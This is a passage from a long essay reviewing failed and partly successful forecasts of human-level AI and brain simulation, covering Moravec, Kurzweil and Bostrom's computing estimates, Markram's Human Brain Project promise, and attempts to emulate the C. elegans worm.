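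Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, one thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. If so, a close match was to be expected. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction. If it was really one three-hundredth, the same match would imply that the brain was ten times faster than he had estimated.

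Moravec's estimate assumed programs so efficient that they needed only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he said was probably too few to simulate a real one. The programs would imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons did together, so he was not proposing to emulate a brain. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he called the step from a small piece of nerve tissue to the whole brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

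The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg questioned that step in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), arguing that the retina is flat and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that could do much more computing. His own rough estimate, based on counting signals between small columns of cortical neurons, was 10¹⁶ operations per second. Moravec replied that he would use something other than the retina if he had a convincing computer equivalent for it. He also thought counting signals was a poor measure of computation, since what matters is the final result.

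Moravec's date for a $1,000 machine stayed in the 2020s despite the higher target, because computers were improving faster. He found that their power had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. By the early 2020s a home computer's graphics card could perform around 10¹⁴ simple operations per second, so this forecast was also roughly right.

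Moravec was less consistent about when the intelligence would follow. In the preface to his 1998 book, he gave forty years, or about 2038, but in *Rise of the Robots* he said that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. He suspected that his schedule was "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the method to a much larger audience in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He counted the brain's connections instead of scaling up from the retina. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second at each connection. That comes to 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's revised figure. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil expected in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would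 reach this speed in 2023.

It did not. Even on a generous count, the computing power that $1,000 could buy in 2023 was more than ten times too low.

Kurzweil expected intelligence to arrive some time after the hardware was ready. According to the AI researcher Tim Dettmers (2015), he thought software was as important as hardware and would take longer, because programmers could develop it only once they had fast computers. He expected engineers to create much of this software by copying the brain's methods, which scanners would reveal in more and more detail. He predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person by conversation.

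His other famous date is 2045, for the "singularity", when machine intelligence would transform civilisation. He based this date on hardware too, projecting that computers would by then have vastly more processing power than all human minds combined. He extended the trend to 2049, when a $1,000 computer would have ten billion times the power of a brain.

At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked why computing power would keep growing at the old rate if machines matched human intelligence decades earlier and then sped up, since they would then be doing the research on new chips themselves. Kurzweil answered that their faster research was what would keep the trend going. That may be true, but he had measured the trend while people were doing the research, so it was weak evidence about what would happen when machines took over.

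Kurzweil's shorter-range predictions are easier to grade. In 2010 he assessed 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book and judged 127 (86%) correct or essentially correct. Outside volunteers who graded the book's predictions for 2009 thought fewer than half were true. Volunteers later judged more than half of its predictions for 2019 false. The book is one of the five case studies from which Armstrong and colleagues concluded that experts are generally overconfident. Many of the predictions were about consumer technology, such as portable computers and speech recognition, so a good score would be only weak evidence for his date for human-level AI.

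As of October 2026, that date is still more than two years away, but it looks less eccentric than it once did. In 1998, Moravec wrote that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within a few decades and found a few centuries more believable. Kurzweil's date falls within the shortest forecasts that the RAND review counted as credible, though the 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a much later median. If a machine does meet Kurzweil's test by 2029, he will have been right about the date but largely wrong about where the software would come from, since engineers built the language models of the 2020s by training them on text rather than by scanning brains.

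### Bostrom's range

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a range for the brain's speed in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). For the upper end he multiplied four numbers:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses per neuron × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal ≈ 10¹⁷ operations per second

This assumes a computer has to simulate every neuron separately. For the lower end, he used Moravec's 10¹⁴, which assumes programmers can find shortcuts.

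The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Bostrom calculated that supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024, depending on whether their speed doubled every 12 or every 18 months. He added that AI researchers might have to wait up to another ten years to use machines that fast. In a 2005 postscript, he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁷ by 2018, so both hardware forecasts came true.

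Bostrom also made what he called "a wild guess" about when the software would be possible. He thought that by about 2012, neuroscientists might know enough about how the brain learns for programmers to use the same principles. He doubted that backpropagation, the usual way to train artificial neural networks, would help much, because it worked well only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. Engineers now use backpropagation to train networks with billions of adjustable connections. Neuroscientists had not worked out the brain's learning methods by 2012, and engineers did not need them to build modern AI.

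He was more careful about when superintelligence would arrive. The paper outlined "the case for" superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, by about 2033. In 2008 he explained that one could also make a case against that prediction, and that he put its probability at less than 50%.

| Forecast | Brain's speed (operations per second) | When the hardware would arrive | When the AI would arrive |
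|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | Before 2010 for $10 million, by 2030 for $1,000 | About 2028 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 2020s for $1,000 | 2038 to 2050 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2023 for $1,000 | 2029 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | 2004 to 2024, in a supercomputer | Possibly by 2033 |

### Why the method seemed so robust

The estimates in the table differ by a factor of 10,000, but the logarithm in the matching formula shrinks the effect on the date. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by

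1.5 × log₂(10) ≈ 1.5 × 3.32 ≈ 5 years.

Moving from the lowest estimate, 10¹³, to the highest, 10¹⁷, delays the predicted date by only 20 years, which was a large part of the method's appeal. Even if Moravec had misjudged the retina or miscounted the neurons, the method would still give a date in the first half of the century.

The predicted date is more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors in the brain estimate. The computers available to AI researchers in 1998 performed about 5 × 10⁸ instructions per second, between 17 and 18 doublings short of 10¹⁴. Researchers' computers would reach 10¹⁴ in 2016 if power doubled every year, but not until 2033 if it doubled every two years. At the 18-month rate, the brain estimate would have to be off by more than a thousandfold to move the date by the same 17 years.

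Later research has not shown that the brain estimates were badly wrong. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy in 2020 and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. That is ten times Moravec's revised figure and a twentieth of Kurzweil's. By Moravec's original figure, some supercomputers have been fast enough for over twenty years. The most likely reason they did not become intelligent is that nobody knew how to program them to be.

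### The three factors

Moravec stated his main assumption in *Power and Presence* (1998), a chapter of his book: "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power." Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available at a given time
- how much people know at that time about intelligence and algorithms
- how much computing power it takes to build AGI with a given amount of knowledge.

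Forecasters can graph the first of these. They have no good measure of the second and know almost nothing about the third.

Let C(t) be the computing power available in year t, K(t) the state of knowledge, and R(K) the computing power that AGI requires given that knowledge. AGI becomes possible when C(t) reaches R(K(t)). Moravec in effect replaced R(K(t)) with a constant, the speed of the brain. But the requirement should fall as people learn more, perhaps from far above the brain's speed to far below it.

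Suppose matching the brain requires a million times more computing power than is available, and available power doubles every 18 months. If the requirement stays fixed, the gap closes in about 30 years. If better algorithms also halve the requirement every 18 months, it closes in about 15. If the initial gap is a trillion times instead of a million, those waits become about 60 and 30 years. A forecaster could not determine which of these cases is real by measuring the brain more accurately.

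Yudkowsky argues that a computer could need less processing power than a brain. One reason is that neurons are slow, typically firing at most about 200 times per second, so the brain has to do many things at once. A computer can do billions of steps one after another, and some tasks take much less computation that way. He also compares computing power to energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

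The energy comparison goes a bit too far, because Moravec had evidence that programs improved as computers got faster, and there is no similar record for energy use. At 10⁶ instructions per second a vision program could follow a white line, at 10⁸ it could follow a road, and at 10⁹ it had a rough sense of three-dimensional space. But these examples show only that speed helped with vision, and Moravec's argument required lack of speed to be the main obstacle to intelligence in general.

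The economist Robin Hanson had pressed Moravec on this in the 1998 commentary. Hanson pointed out that the examples came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they needed so much computing power. Those researchers worked on problems where they thought progress was limited by how much their programs knew, so faster computers might not help much. Hanson also asked whether Moravec would fire most AI researchers and spend the money on supercomputers for the rest.

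Moravec built a small model to examine the question. In it, 1,000 researchers on ordinary computers would reach full AI in year 20, while ten researchers on supercomputers would have the necessary hardware in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. He agreed that in extreme cases like this one, something other than computing power would limit progress in AI, though he still thought computing power was "the pacing factor" under the conditions of the day. He therefore accepted that the date also depended on how quickly people made discoveries, which his graph left out.

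Yudkowsky made a failed prediction himself in 1999, when he wrote as a teenager that the most realistic estimate for an AI that could improve itself to superhuman levels was 2020. He mentions this in the dialogue and asks readers not to treat it as an argument for either side. He also admits that the success of systems such as AlphaGo and GPT-3 surprised him, because he had expected AI to need more specialised engineering for each field.

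### The case for Moravec

AI's progress since about 2010 is the best defence of Moravec. Neural networks were an old idea that had impressed few researchers. The networks overtook hand-written programs at recognising images and speech, and later at using language, after engineers began training them on fast graphics chips with much larger sets of examples. Better algorithms mattered too, but many were useful only because hardware had become fast enough to run them. McCarthy's view that the computers of the 1970s lacked only the right programs now looks much less plausible than Moravec's.

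Moravec also had an explanation for why AI progress was disappointing for so long after the forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s. He calculated that general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about a million instructions per second. Funding had shrunk and more groups shared it, so researchers bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones. On this account, AI research had barely begun by 1990, and its earlier failures were a poor guide to its future progress.

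He even anticipated how companies would build such systems. In 1998 he noted that programs for reading text had relied on hand-made rules when computers were slow, and had switched to learning from examples as computers got faster. He expected manufacturers to run the learning on large collections of training data, using computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, and then copy the results into many cheaper machines. AI companies now do much the same, training a model once in a large data centre and then running many copies of it.

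Even so, the brain's speed is a poor basis for predicting the year AGI will arrive. Supercomputers passed 10¹³ operations per second in the early 2000s and 10¹⁴ by 2005, but AI made little progress at either point. The progress came later, when AI researchers themselves could afford enough computing power to train large networks. The computing power needed for training is a different quantity from the speed needed to run a finished mind, and Cotra tried to estimate the training quantity in her 2020 forecast.

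## Henry Markram's promise of a simulated human brain within ten years

While Moravec and Kurzweil asked when a computer would be as fast as a brain, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), wanted to copy the brain itself. In 1994 he became the first scientist to attach microscopic pipettes to two living neurons at once and measure the signals between them. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, a 2015 investigation, recounts that he then became frustrated with neuroscience, which was producing tens of thousands of studies a year but, as he saw it, little progress in treating brain disorders. His son had autism, and Markram wanted to step inside a simulation of the boy's brain and see the world as the boy did.

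EPFL and IBM launched Markram's Blue Brain Project in July 2005. The Kurzweil Library's summary, *Mission to build a simulated brain begins* (2005), gave the goal as simulating the entire human brain, down to its molecules. The team would start with a small column of cortex, then copy it thousands of times to make a complete neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Building the neocortex this way would take at least a decade.

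In *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, Markram (2006) wrote that he expected an accurate model of a neocortical column within two years and a detailed model of the neocortex within five. A cell-by-cell model of the entire brain would "probably take the next decade", though he said he might be wrong by a decade or two. Three months later, according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*, he told an audience at the university that the project "may not be completed in our lifetime".

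### How to build a piece of cortex

At the launch, Markram said that most theorists simulated the brain with artificial neural networks, which was "not our goal" (Taipei Times, 2005). He wanted to simulate neurons with realistic branches and chemistry. He began with the cortical column, a cylinder of tissue about half a millimetre across and 1.5 millimetres tall. He regarded it as the basic module of the cortex and thought the human brain had about a million of them. If he was right, most of the work lay in modelling one column accurately.

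Nobody could measure every cell and connection in even one column, so the team sampled some of them and generated the rest from statistics. The 2006 article describes the steps:

1. Researchers record from thousands of neurons in slices of two-week-old rats' brains, trace the cells' shapes and sort them into types.
2. A program uses the statistics for each type to generate as many virtual neurons as the model needs, each slightly different.
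3. It gives every virtual neuron a set of ion channels, the pores that carry electric current through a cell's membrane, and adjusts them until the neuron fires like the real ones.
4. It packs about 10,000 neurons into a virtual column, with the right mix of types in each layer.
5. It finds the places where the output branch of one neuron touches another neuron, and moves the cells about until the number of touches matches the measurements.
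6. It turns some of these touches into synapses, following the measured odds that one type connects to another, and gives each synapse properties from the range measured for its class.

Markram saw the first column built this way as his proof of concept. In 2008 the team tested it with a simulated electrical pulse. Activity spread between the layers, oscillated much as it does in a slice of living brain, and continued after the pulse ended.

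### The talk and the arithmetic behind it

Markram (2009) presented the plan to the public in July 2009 in *A brain in a supercomputer*, describing the mission as building "a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain". He said that a handful of equations were enough to simulate the activity of the neocortex, but the calculations for a single neuron required a whole laptop. He ended with the promise that made him famous, "We can do it within 10 years", and said that if the team succeeded, it would send a hologram to talk to the TED audience in 2019. He did not repeat his earlier warning that he could be off by a decade or two.

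Markram's ten-year timeline was shorter than the usual trend in computer speeds would suggest. In 2006 he had estimated that simulating a human brain in the same detail as the column would take about a million times more computing power than he had. If computing power doubled every 18 months, that increase would take about 30 years. But he also listed ways to make the simulation more efficient. Better software might save a factor of 100 to 1,000, reprogrammable chips up to 100, and chips designed for the purpose another 10 to 100. Multiplied together, these come to between 10⁵ and 10⁷, so he concluded that simulating a human brain might be possible "in principle" with the technology of 2006, though this required all of the savings to work out.

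By 2012 he was relying on faster computers instead. In Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*, he wrote that a cell-by-cell model of the human brain needed an "exascale" machine, one that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that such machines were due around 2020. In 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine to pass that speed on the standard ranking. His hardware forecast was only about two years early, a small error for this field, but no simulated human brain followed.

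### IBM's simulated cat

Four months after Markram's talk, Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced that his team had simulated a brain on the scale of a cat's. The network had 1.6 billion neurons and almost nine trillion synapses, more of each than a cat's cortex has. Modha's team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a major award in supercomputing.

In a furious open letter to IBM's chief technical officer, Markram called the work a "hoax" and a "scam" and accused Modha of "mass deception", according to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*. People in the field called the quarrel the "catfight".

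Apart from the insults, Markram had a good point. IBM's model used point neurons, which leave out a cell's branches. He had already written in 2006 that such models were hard to interpret, because there are many ways to engineer a given function and no way of knowing which one the brain uses. He had also calculated that his own Blue Gene could simulate 100 million simple neurons, about as many as a mouse has, but he did not call such a simulation a mouse brain.

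IBM's team showed that a supercomputer could run a network of that size, but not that the network could do anything a cat does. The same objection applies to Markram's project, because a network with the right number of neurons may still not behave like a brain, even if the neurons have the right branches. Markram assumed that biological detail was what the network lacked, and nobody had tested that assumption on a whole brain of any size.

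### What the European Commission paid for

In 2009 the European Commission began planning "flagship" grants worth about a billion euros each, partly because it feared that Europe was falling behind the United States in computing. Markram assembled a consortium and applied for one. The Human Brain Project's proposal of October 2010 gave its main goal as "to pave the way to simulating the complete human brain". The partners promised to solve the technological problems of simulating the brain down to the molecular level, but did not promise the simulation itself.

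Markram's statements varied with the audience. In 2011 he told *Science* that his team was building "a facility to build brain models", not just a model, and that the result would be "far more boring" than the public hoped. RT Flash reported that at a Commission conference that May, he said copying the roughly 100 billion neurons of a human brain would take an exascale computer, and that he hoped for one to three billion euros. A year later, he wrote in *Scientific American* that scientists could be running the first simulations of the human brain by the end of the decade.

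The final application, dated October 2012, emphasized computing. The blog Ciencia en Canoa (2013) reproduced its summary, which gives the goal as "a completely new ICT infrastructure" (information and communication technology) for neuroscience, medicine and computing. The same sentence ends with the partners' hope "ultimately to emulate" the brain's "computational capabilities".

A secret jury of 25 experts, most from outside neuroscience but including at least one neuroscientist, chose the project from six finalists. When the Commission announced the award on 23 January 2013, the idea of simulating a brain had many neuroscientists "in an uproar", according to National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?*. The first grant covered three years. In its description in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the partners commit to first versions of six computing platforms,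 including one for brain simulation, but set no date for a simulated human brain. The scientists who signed the contract had agreed to build software and databases, although people who had only watched the talk were expecting a brain by 2019.

### The revolt of 2014

Neuroscientists were already angry with the project when its leaders dropped cognitive neuroscience (the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour) from the core programme. In an open letter in July 2014, more than 800 scientists attacked the project's science and management and threatened a boycott.

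A mediation committee of 27 scientists examined the dispute, and all but two agreed with the critics on almost every point. The mediators found that Markram and two other scientists controlled the board that distributed money among 112 institutions, and that the board had funded its own members' projects. Markram also sat on all the boards that were supposed to advise him. The mediators blamed the project for raising "unrealistic expectations" and losing scientific credibility as a result.

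Markram lost his place in the executive leadership. The new managers brought cognitive neuroscience back and required every group, including his, to reapply for money every two years. They also shifted the work towards data tools and software useful for more than simulating a brain. Some critics had supported those tools all along. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist on the mediation committee, and Zachary Mainen, who helped organise the letter, both backed the plans for shared data and mathematical models.

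### What the 2015 model could do

Markram and about 80 colleagues published their model of rat cortex in the journal *Cell* in October 2015. It represented a little less than a third of a cubic millimetre of tissue, with about 31,000 neurons, classified by shape into 55 types, and 37 million synapses. The model reproduced several findings from brain slices and living animals without being tuned to match each one. Its neurons also switched between firing together and firing independently when the team changed the simulated calcium level.

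In *How Blue is the Sky?* (2021), Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist and prominent critic of the project, called the simulation the most detailed ever made of a piece of sensory cortex. However, he did not think that realistic-looking activity proved the model right. Waves of activity travel across the simulated tissue as they do across a living brain, but they also appear in large models with much simpler neurons, so they are weak evidence that the added detail was correct.

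Christof Koch and Michael Buice of the Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, proposed a stricter test, modelled on Turing's. A trained observer would try to tell recordings of a real brain from those of a computer simulation. The modellers would add a biological mechanism only if the observer could detect its effect. Koch and Buice thought that by this standard, much of the fine detail in the 2015 model was probably irrelevant to some of its main predictions. Some of the numbers that determined how easily the network became active came from simple formulas fitted to data rather than from the detailed biology.

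### Why faster computers were not enough

In 2012 Markram wrote that existing supercomputers were powerful enough for a cellular model of a whole rat brain, which has 200 million neurons. His 2015 model had one neuron for every 6,500 in that brain. If he was right about the computers, something other than computing power was limiting the project.

The most obvious gap was the wiring. Suppose that neurons of one type connect to neurons of another type 10% of the time. Between 1,000 neurons of each type there are a million possible connections, so the modeller has to make about 100,000 of them without knowing which. The number of ways to choose them is about 1 followed by 141,000 zeros. The Blue Brain team narrowed the choice by working out where the neurons' branches touch, but an enormous number of circuits still fit the statistics equally well. A rat's memories and skills presumably depend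 on which circuit it has. Generating more circuits on a faster computer would not identify the rat's, because nobody measured it.

Markram accepted that he could not measure all the connections. He argued that a brain grows in the womb by following rules, not a list of connections, and that a modeller who knew the rules could grow one too. He also said in his TED talk that when his team changed the neurons in the column, the individual connections changed but the overall pattern stayed the same.

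This is a reasonable argument for simulating a newborn brain. Genes cannot specify every synapse, so much of the exact wiring at birth may not matter. But Markram's team had discovered only some of the rules, and a newborn brain still has to learn nearly everything that makes an adult intelligent. To reproduce that learning, the modellers would need to know how experience strengthens or weakens each kind of synapse, and give the model a body and years of experience. Markram wrote in 2012 that the first whole-brain simulations would not develop as a child does, and that his team would still have to build the machinery for learning. The 2015 model left out long-term learning, non-neuronal cells and most of the chemicals that change how neurons respond.

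Synaptic strengths were also a problem, because the data came mainly from slices of rat or mouse brain at room temperature, cut off from any behaviour. Frégnac adds that matching a neuron's output doesn't show that its inputs are right, since different mixtures of excitation and inhibition can make a neuron fire in exactly the same way. A model can therefore match one set of recordings and still fail when conditions change.

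Many neuroscientists doubted that even a perfect copy of a brain would explain much. They said that copying a computer's hardware atom by atom would likewise teach an engineer little about its software. This is a strong objection to Markram's scientific aims, but a weaker one to building an intelligent machine by copying a brain. An exact copy of a working computer, including the contents of its memory, would run the same programs whether or not anyone understood them, but Markram did not have the equivalent data for a brain.

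### What existed in 2023

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without a simulated human brain. A panel appointed by the European Commission reviewed the project's ten years. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) put the EU's spending at €607 million. More than 500 researchers at 155 institutions took part and produced over 3,000 publications.

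The panel judged the results impressive. Its list includes:

- a three-dimensional atlas of the human brain, which it considered one of the most complete in existence
- EBRAINS, an online platform where researchers share data, models and software
- two types of computer with brain-inspired chips, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, which outside researchers can use
- the Virtual Brain, software that doctors are testing in a clinical trial to help plan epilepsy treatment for individual patients.

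The Virtual Brain shows how much the meaning of "brain simulation" had changed. It represents whole regions of a patient's brain with simplified equations instead of trying to copy each cell, yet it may prove more useful to patients than anything in Markram's original plan. The Human Brain Project's closing brochure, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, also lists a spin-off company that helps paralysed people to walk.

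The panel treated computing infrastructure as the project's objective, and by that measure the project largely succeeded. On its website, the Human Brain Project quotes a 2012 goal of laying "the technical foundation" for a new kind of brain research and says that the project "has delivered". That is a fair reading of much of the final application, though it omits the hope of emulating the brain's capabilities. The website gives the view of the people who ran the project, and the panel worked for the body that funded it. Neither assessed Markram's 2009 promise of a simulated human brain within ten years.

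Frégnac reported in 2021 that the Blue Brain Project, which had continued separately in Lausanne, had moved its own end point to 2050. The project closed in December 2024.

### The largest simulations since then

Other groups have now run models as large as the ones Markram imagined. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in 2024 that it had simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. The team used brain scans to adjust the model until its activity resembled the scanned person's, both at rest and during a task. But brain scans measure blood flow averaged over very large numbers of neurons, so a good match is only weak evidence that the model's individual cells, which were simple point neurons, behave like real ones.

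In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications presented a model of the whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The model is closer to what Markram had in mind because its neurons have branches and realistic electrical properties. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The team showed that a computer could run such a model at a usable speed, but not that the model could see, learn or control a body as a mouse does.

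Around the start of 2026, researchers at the Jülich research centre in Germany reported that their exascale machine, JUPITER, could handle a network of about 20 billion point neurons and 100 trillion connections, roughly the size of the human cerebral cortex. This too is an achievement of scale. Nobody has a wiring diagram of a human cortex to load into the machine, and mapping one is a separate and much slower project.

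None of these models meets Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum definition of a brain emulation, because none has an accurate map of an individual brain's connections. But they do settle one question from 2009 by showing that computers can now hold a network with as many neurons as the human brain, and that this alone does not produce anything that thinks.

### Whether Markram predicted AGI

A simulated brain need not be an AGI, since it could reproduce the brain's electrical rhythms without thinking. An early description of Blue Brain, reposted by the blog Now Toward the Future (2009), reads, "It is not an artificial intelligence project."

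Markram was less clear. In his 2006 article he compared Blue Brain with the chess computer Deep Blue and wrote that his approach would allow "a fundamentally different form of intelligence to emerge". The 2010 proposal promised research towards "genuine intelligence for robots" and suggested that such robots could work as carers, butlers and personal tutors. In 2012 he described connecting the simulated brain to a virtual body, teaching it skills and judging whether it was "truly intelligent".

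A blogger at The Ness (2009), writing the day after the TED talk, also thought that modelling the mammalian brain would help AI researchers build AI. He hoped Markram was right about the ten years but warned that the timing of such milestones was very hard to predict.

Markram never gave a year for AGI. The closest he came was the hologram, since a simulated brain that could address an audience would need language and probably much more. His promise was therefore a failed prediction about simulating the brain. Counting it as a failed AGI prediction also requires assuming that a working simulation would be a working mind, an assumption he encouraged.

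### Did the money set the date?

The ten-year deadline seems to have been written for a grant application, since the flagship grants also ran for ten years. Christoph Ebell, who became the project's executive director after the revolt, told Scientific American that Markram had told officials "exactly what they wanted to hear". He described meetings where someone would ask for more exciting wording, and everyone, including the scientists, would then start repeating it. Frégnac suggests that ten years is also short enough to convince funders that they will live to see the result.

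But the prospect of a billion euros in flagship money cannot explain Markram's ten-year figure, because he used it in June 2005 and again in February 2006, and the Commission did not start the competition until 2009. He may still have had some reason to sound optimistic, since Blue Brain needed support from IBM and EPFL in those years.

The wording of the application also suggests that Markram did not make the promise only to win the grant. If he had, the boldest version should be in the proposal. He gave that version in a talk to the general public, and the following year's proposal is more cautiously worded.

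Incentives explain other parts of the story better. Between 2006 and 2009, Markram dropped his warnings that the work might take decades longer, as the competition was starting. This may be a coincidence, since a fifteen-minute talk leaves little room for caveats. The competition also rewarded whoever promised most, and a jury with few neuroscientists made the decision. A more sceptical funder could have declined to fund the same promise.

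Once the Commission had paid for the project, it had its own reasons not to call it a failure. Frégnac argues that projects of this size are "doomed to succeed" because their funders have spent too much to turn back. He quotes Markram as saying in 2020 that even the worst outcome would teach researchers that what they had put into the model "was not enough".

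## The worm with 302 neurons that was to be emulated by 2014

Markram planned to work up to the human brain from the rat's, which has 200 million neurons. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons. It is about a millimetre long, lives for roughly two weeks and has only about 1,000 cells, yet it searches for food, avoids harm, sleeps and learns from experience. Its body is transparent, so researchers can watch its neurons while it is alive, and laboratory worms are nearly identical genetically. Anyone able to copy a human brain should presumably be able to copy this animal first.

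Biologists also mapped the worm's wiring before any other animal's. John White and colleagues published the map in 1986, after 15 years of work. Their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, was not powerful enough, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed microscope images. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the map is a composite. White's team assembled it from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male, assuming that all worms have nearly the same wiring.

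The blogger Jeff Kaufman noted that computers had been able to simulate 302 neurons since at least 1986, so hardware was not the obstacle. This makes the worm a better test of brain emulation than Markram's project, where a shortage of computing power could partly explain the failure.

### OpenWorm and Nemaload

Kaufman looked for a working simulation in 2011, partly because Robin Hanson thought that copying brains was the most likely route to artificial intelligence. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Kaufman, 2011) reports only three projects that had tried to simulate the whole worm, none of which had got very far. The most successful was at Hiroshima University, where a simulated worm responded to virtual pokes on the head. The Hiroshima model was a simulation and not an emulation, because the team did not know the strengths of the worm's connections and had a learning program search for values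 that made the simulated worm react like a real one.

Two people already making new attempts replied to Kaufman in the comments. One was Stephen Larson, who coordinated OpenWorm, a project that grew out of a New Year's resolution the engineer Giovanni Idili posted on Twitter on January 1, 2010. Its contributors planned to start from the wiring map, add whatever biologists knew about each cell, and connect the neurons to a simulated body. If the body moved like a worm, the simulated neurons were probably working at least partly as real ones do. Larson knew that much of the data was missing, but he argued that an unfinished simulation would show biologists which measurements to make next.

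David Dalrymple, a graduate student at MIT, thought the wiring map was not much help. He compared it to a circuit diagram with everything erased but the wires. For his project, Nemaload, he planned to collect data from living worms using optogenetics, in which researchers give neurons light-sensitive proteins and then switch the neurons on or off with light. He wanted to build an automated machine that stimulated one neuron, recorded how the others responded, and used a statistical model to choose the next neuron to stimulate. After thousands of rounds, he would have a description of how the neurons affect one another.

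Dalrymple expected to finish emulating the worm in two to three years, though he called himself "a disciple of Kurzweil" and admitted that this made him prone to predicting ridiculously early dates. When another commenter asked for a prediction precise enough to record on PredictionBook, a website that tracks forecasts, Dalrymple gave two probabilities. The commenter who doubted him most also gave a numerical estimate.

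| Forecast | Forecaster | Probability | Did it come true? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system will exist on June 8, 2014 | Dalrymple | 76% | No | 0.58 |
| The same simulation will exist on January 1, 2020 | Dalrymple | 99.8% | No | 0.996 |
| There will be no whole brain emulation of the worm by 2015 | A commenter | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |

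### How bad the forecasts were

Dalrymple's second score is almost the worst possible, and he would have done far better by answering 50% to both questions.

However, the two failures count against him more as one large mistake than as two independent ones. A simulation that existed in 2014 would presumably still exist in 2020, so if there was none in 2020, the 2014 forecast had to be wrong as well.

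Together, though, the two probabilities imply that he expected to learn little from a missed deadline. He gave a 24% chance that the simulation would not exist by June 2014, and nearly all of that (23.8 points) was for it arriving later but before 2020. By his own numbers, if he missed the 2014 date, he should still have been 0.238 / 0.24 ≈ 99% sure of success by 2020. Most people would want to lower their confidence by more than that after their three-year project had failed.

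Another commenter objected that the chance of a disaster big enough to disrupt civilisation might exceed 0.2% on its own. Dalrymple replied that he assigned about 0.04% to some disruption of neuroscience and 0.16% to the worm being so hard to emulate that the work took eight years. He readily accepted that this was the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, and said that knowing about the fallacy did not make it go away.

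He also declined to define "complete", because he would know he had succeeded when the result satisfied him. The vagueness did not matter much in this case, since nobody has claimed to have built a simulation that comes close, and PredictionBook users judged both forecasts wrong.

The commenter who put the chance of failure at 90% based his forecast on doctoral projects in general and did not discuss neuroscience. He reasoned that doctoral students are wildly optimistic in their first year or two, and that Dalrymple would probably have enough to graduate after five or six years but would end up nowhere near the original goal. One correct forecast is weak evidence that he was a good forecaster, but anyone could have used his method in 2011 without knowing about worms.

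### What a wiring map leaves out

The Hiroshima team had to invent connection strengths because nobody could read them off a real worm. Kaufman explained the difficulty in *We Haven’t Uploaded Worms* (2014) with a simple model of a neuron. The neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … > θ

Here each x is 1 if the sending neuron is active and 0 if it is not, w is the strength of the connection, and θ is the threshold. A wiring map shows which neurons send inputs, but not w or θ, so circuits with the same wiring can behave differently. Suppose neurons A and B connect to a third. If both weights are +1 and the threshold is 1.5, the third neuron fires only when A and B are active together. If the threshold is 0.5, it fires when either is active. If the threshold stays at 0.5 but B's weight is −1, the third neuron fires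 only when A is active and B is silent.

Real neurons are more complicated than this in several ways:

- **Sign.** A synapse can excite or inhibit the receiving cell, and the molecules a neuron makes do not always settle which. For example, the temperature-sensing neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, yet its overall effect is to excite it.
- **Electrical properties.** Only a few of the worm's neurons seem to fire all-or-nothing pulses. Many send graded signals, so the threshold model above probably describes them badly.
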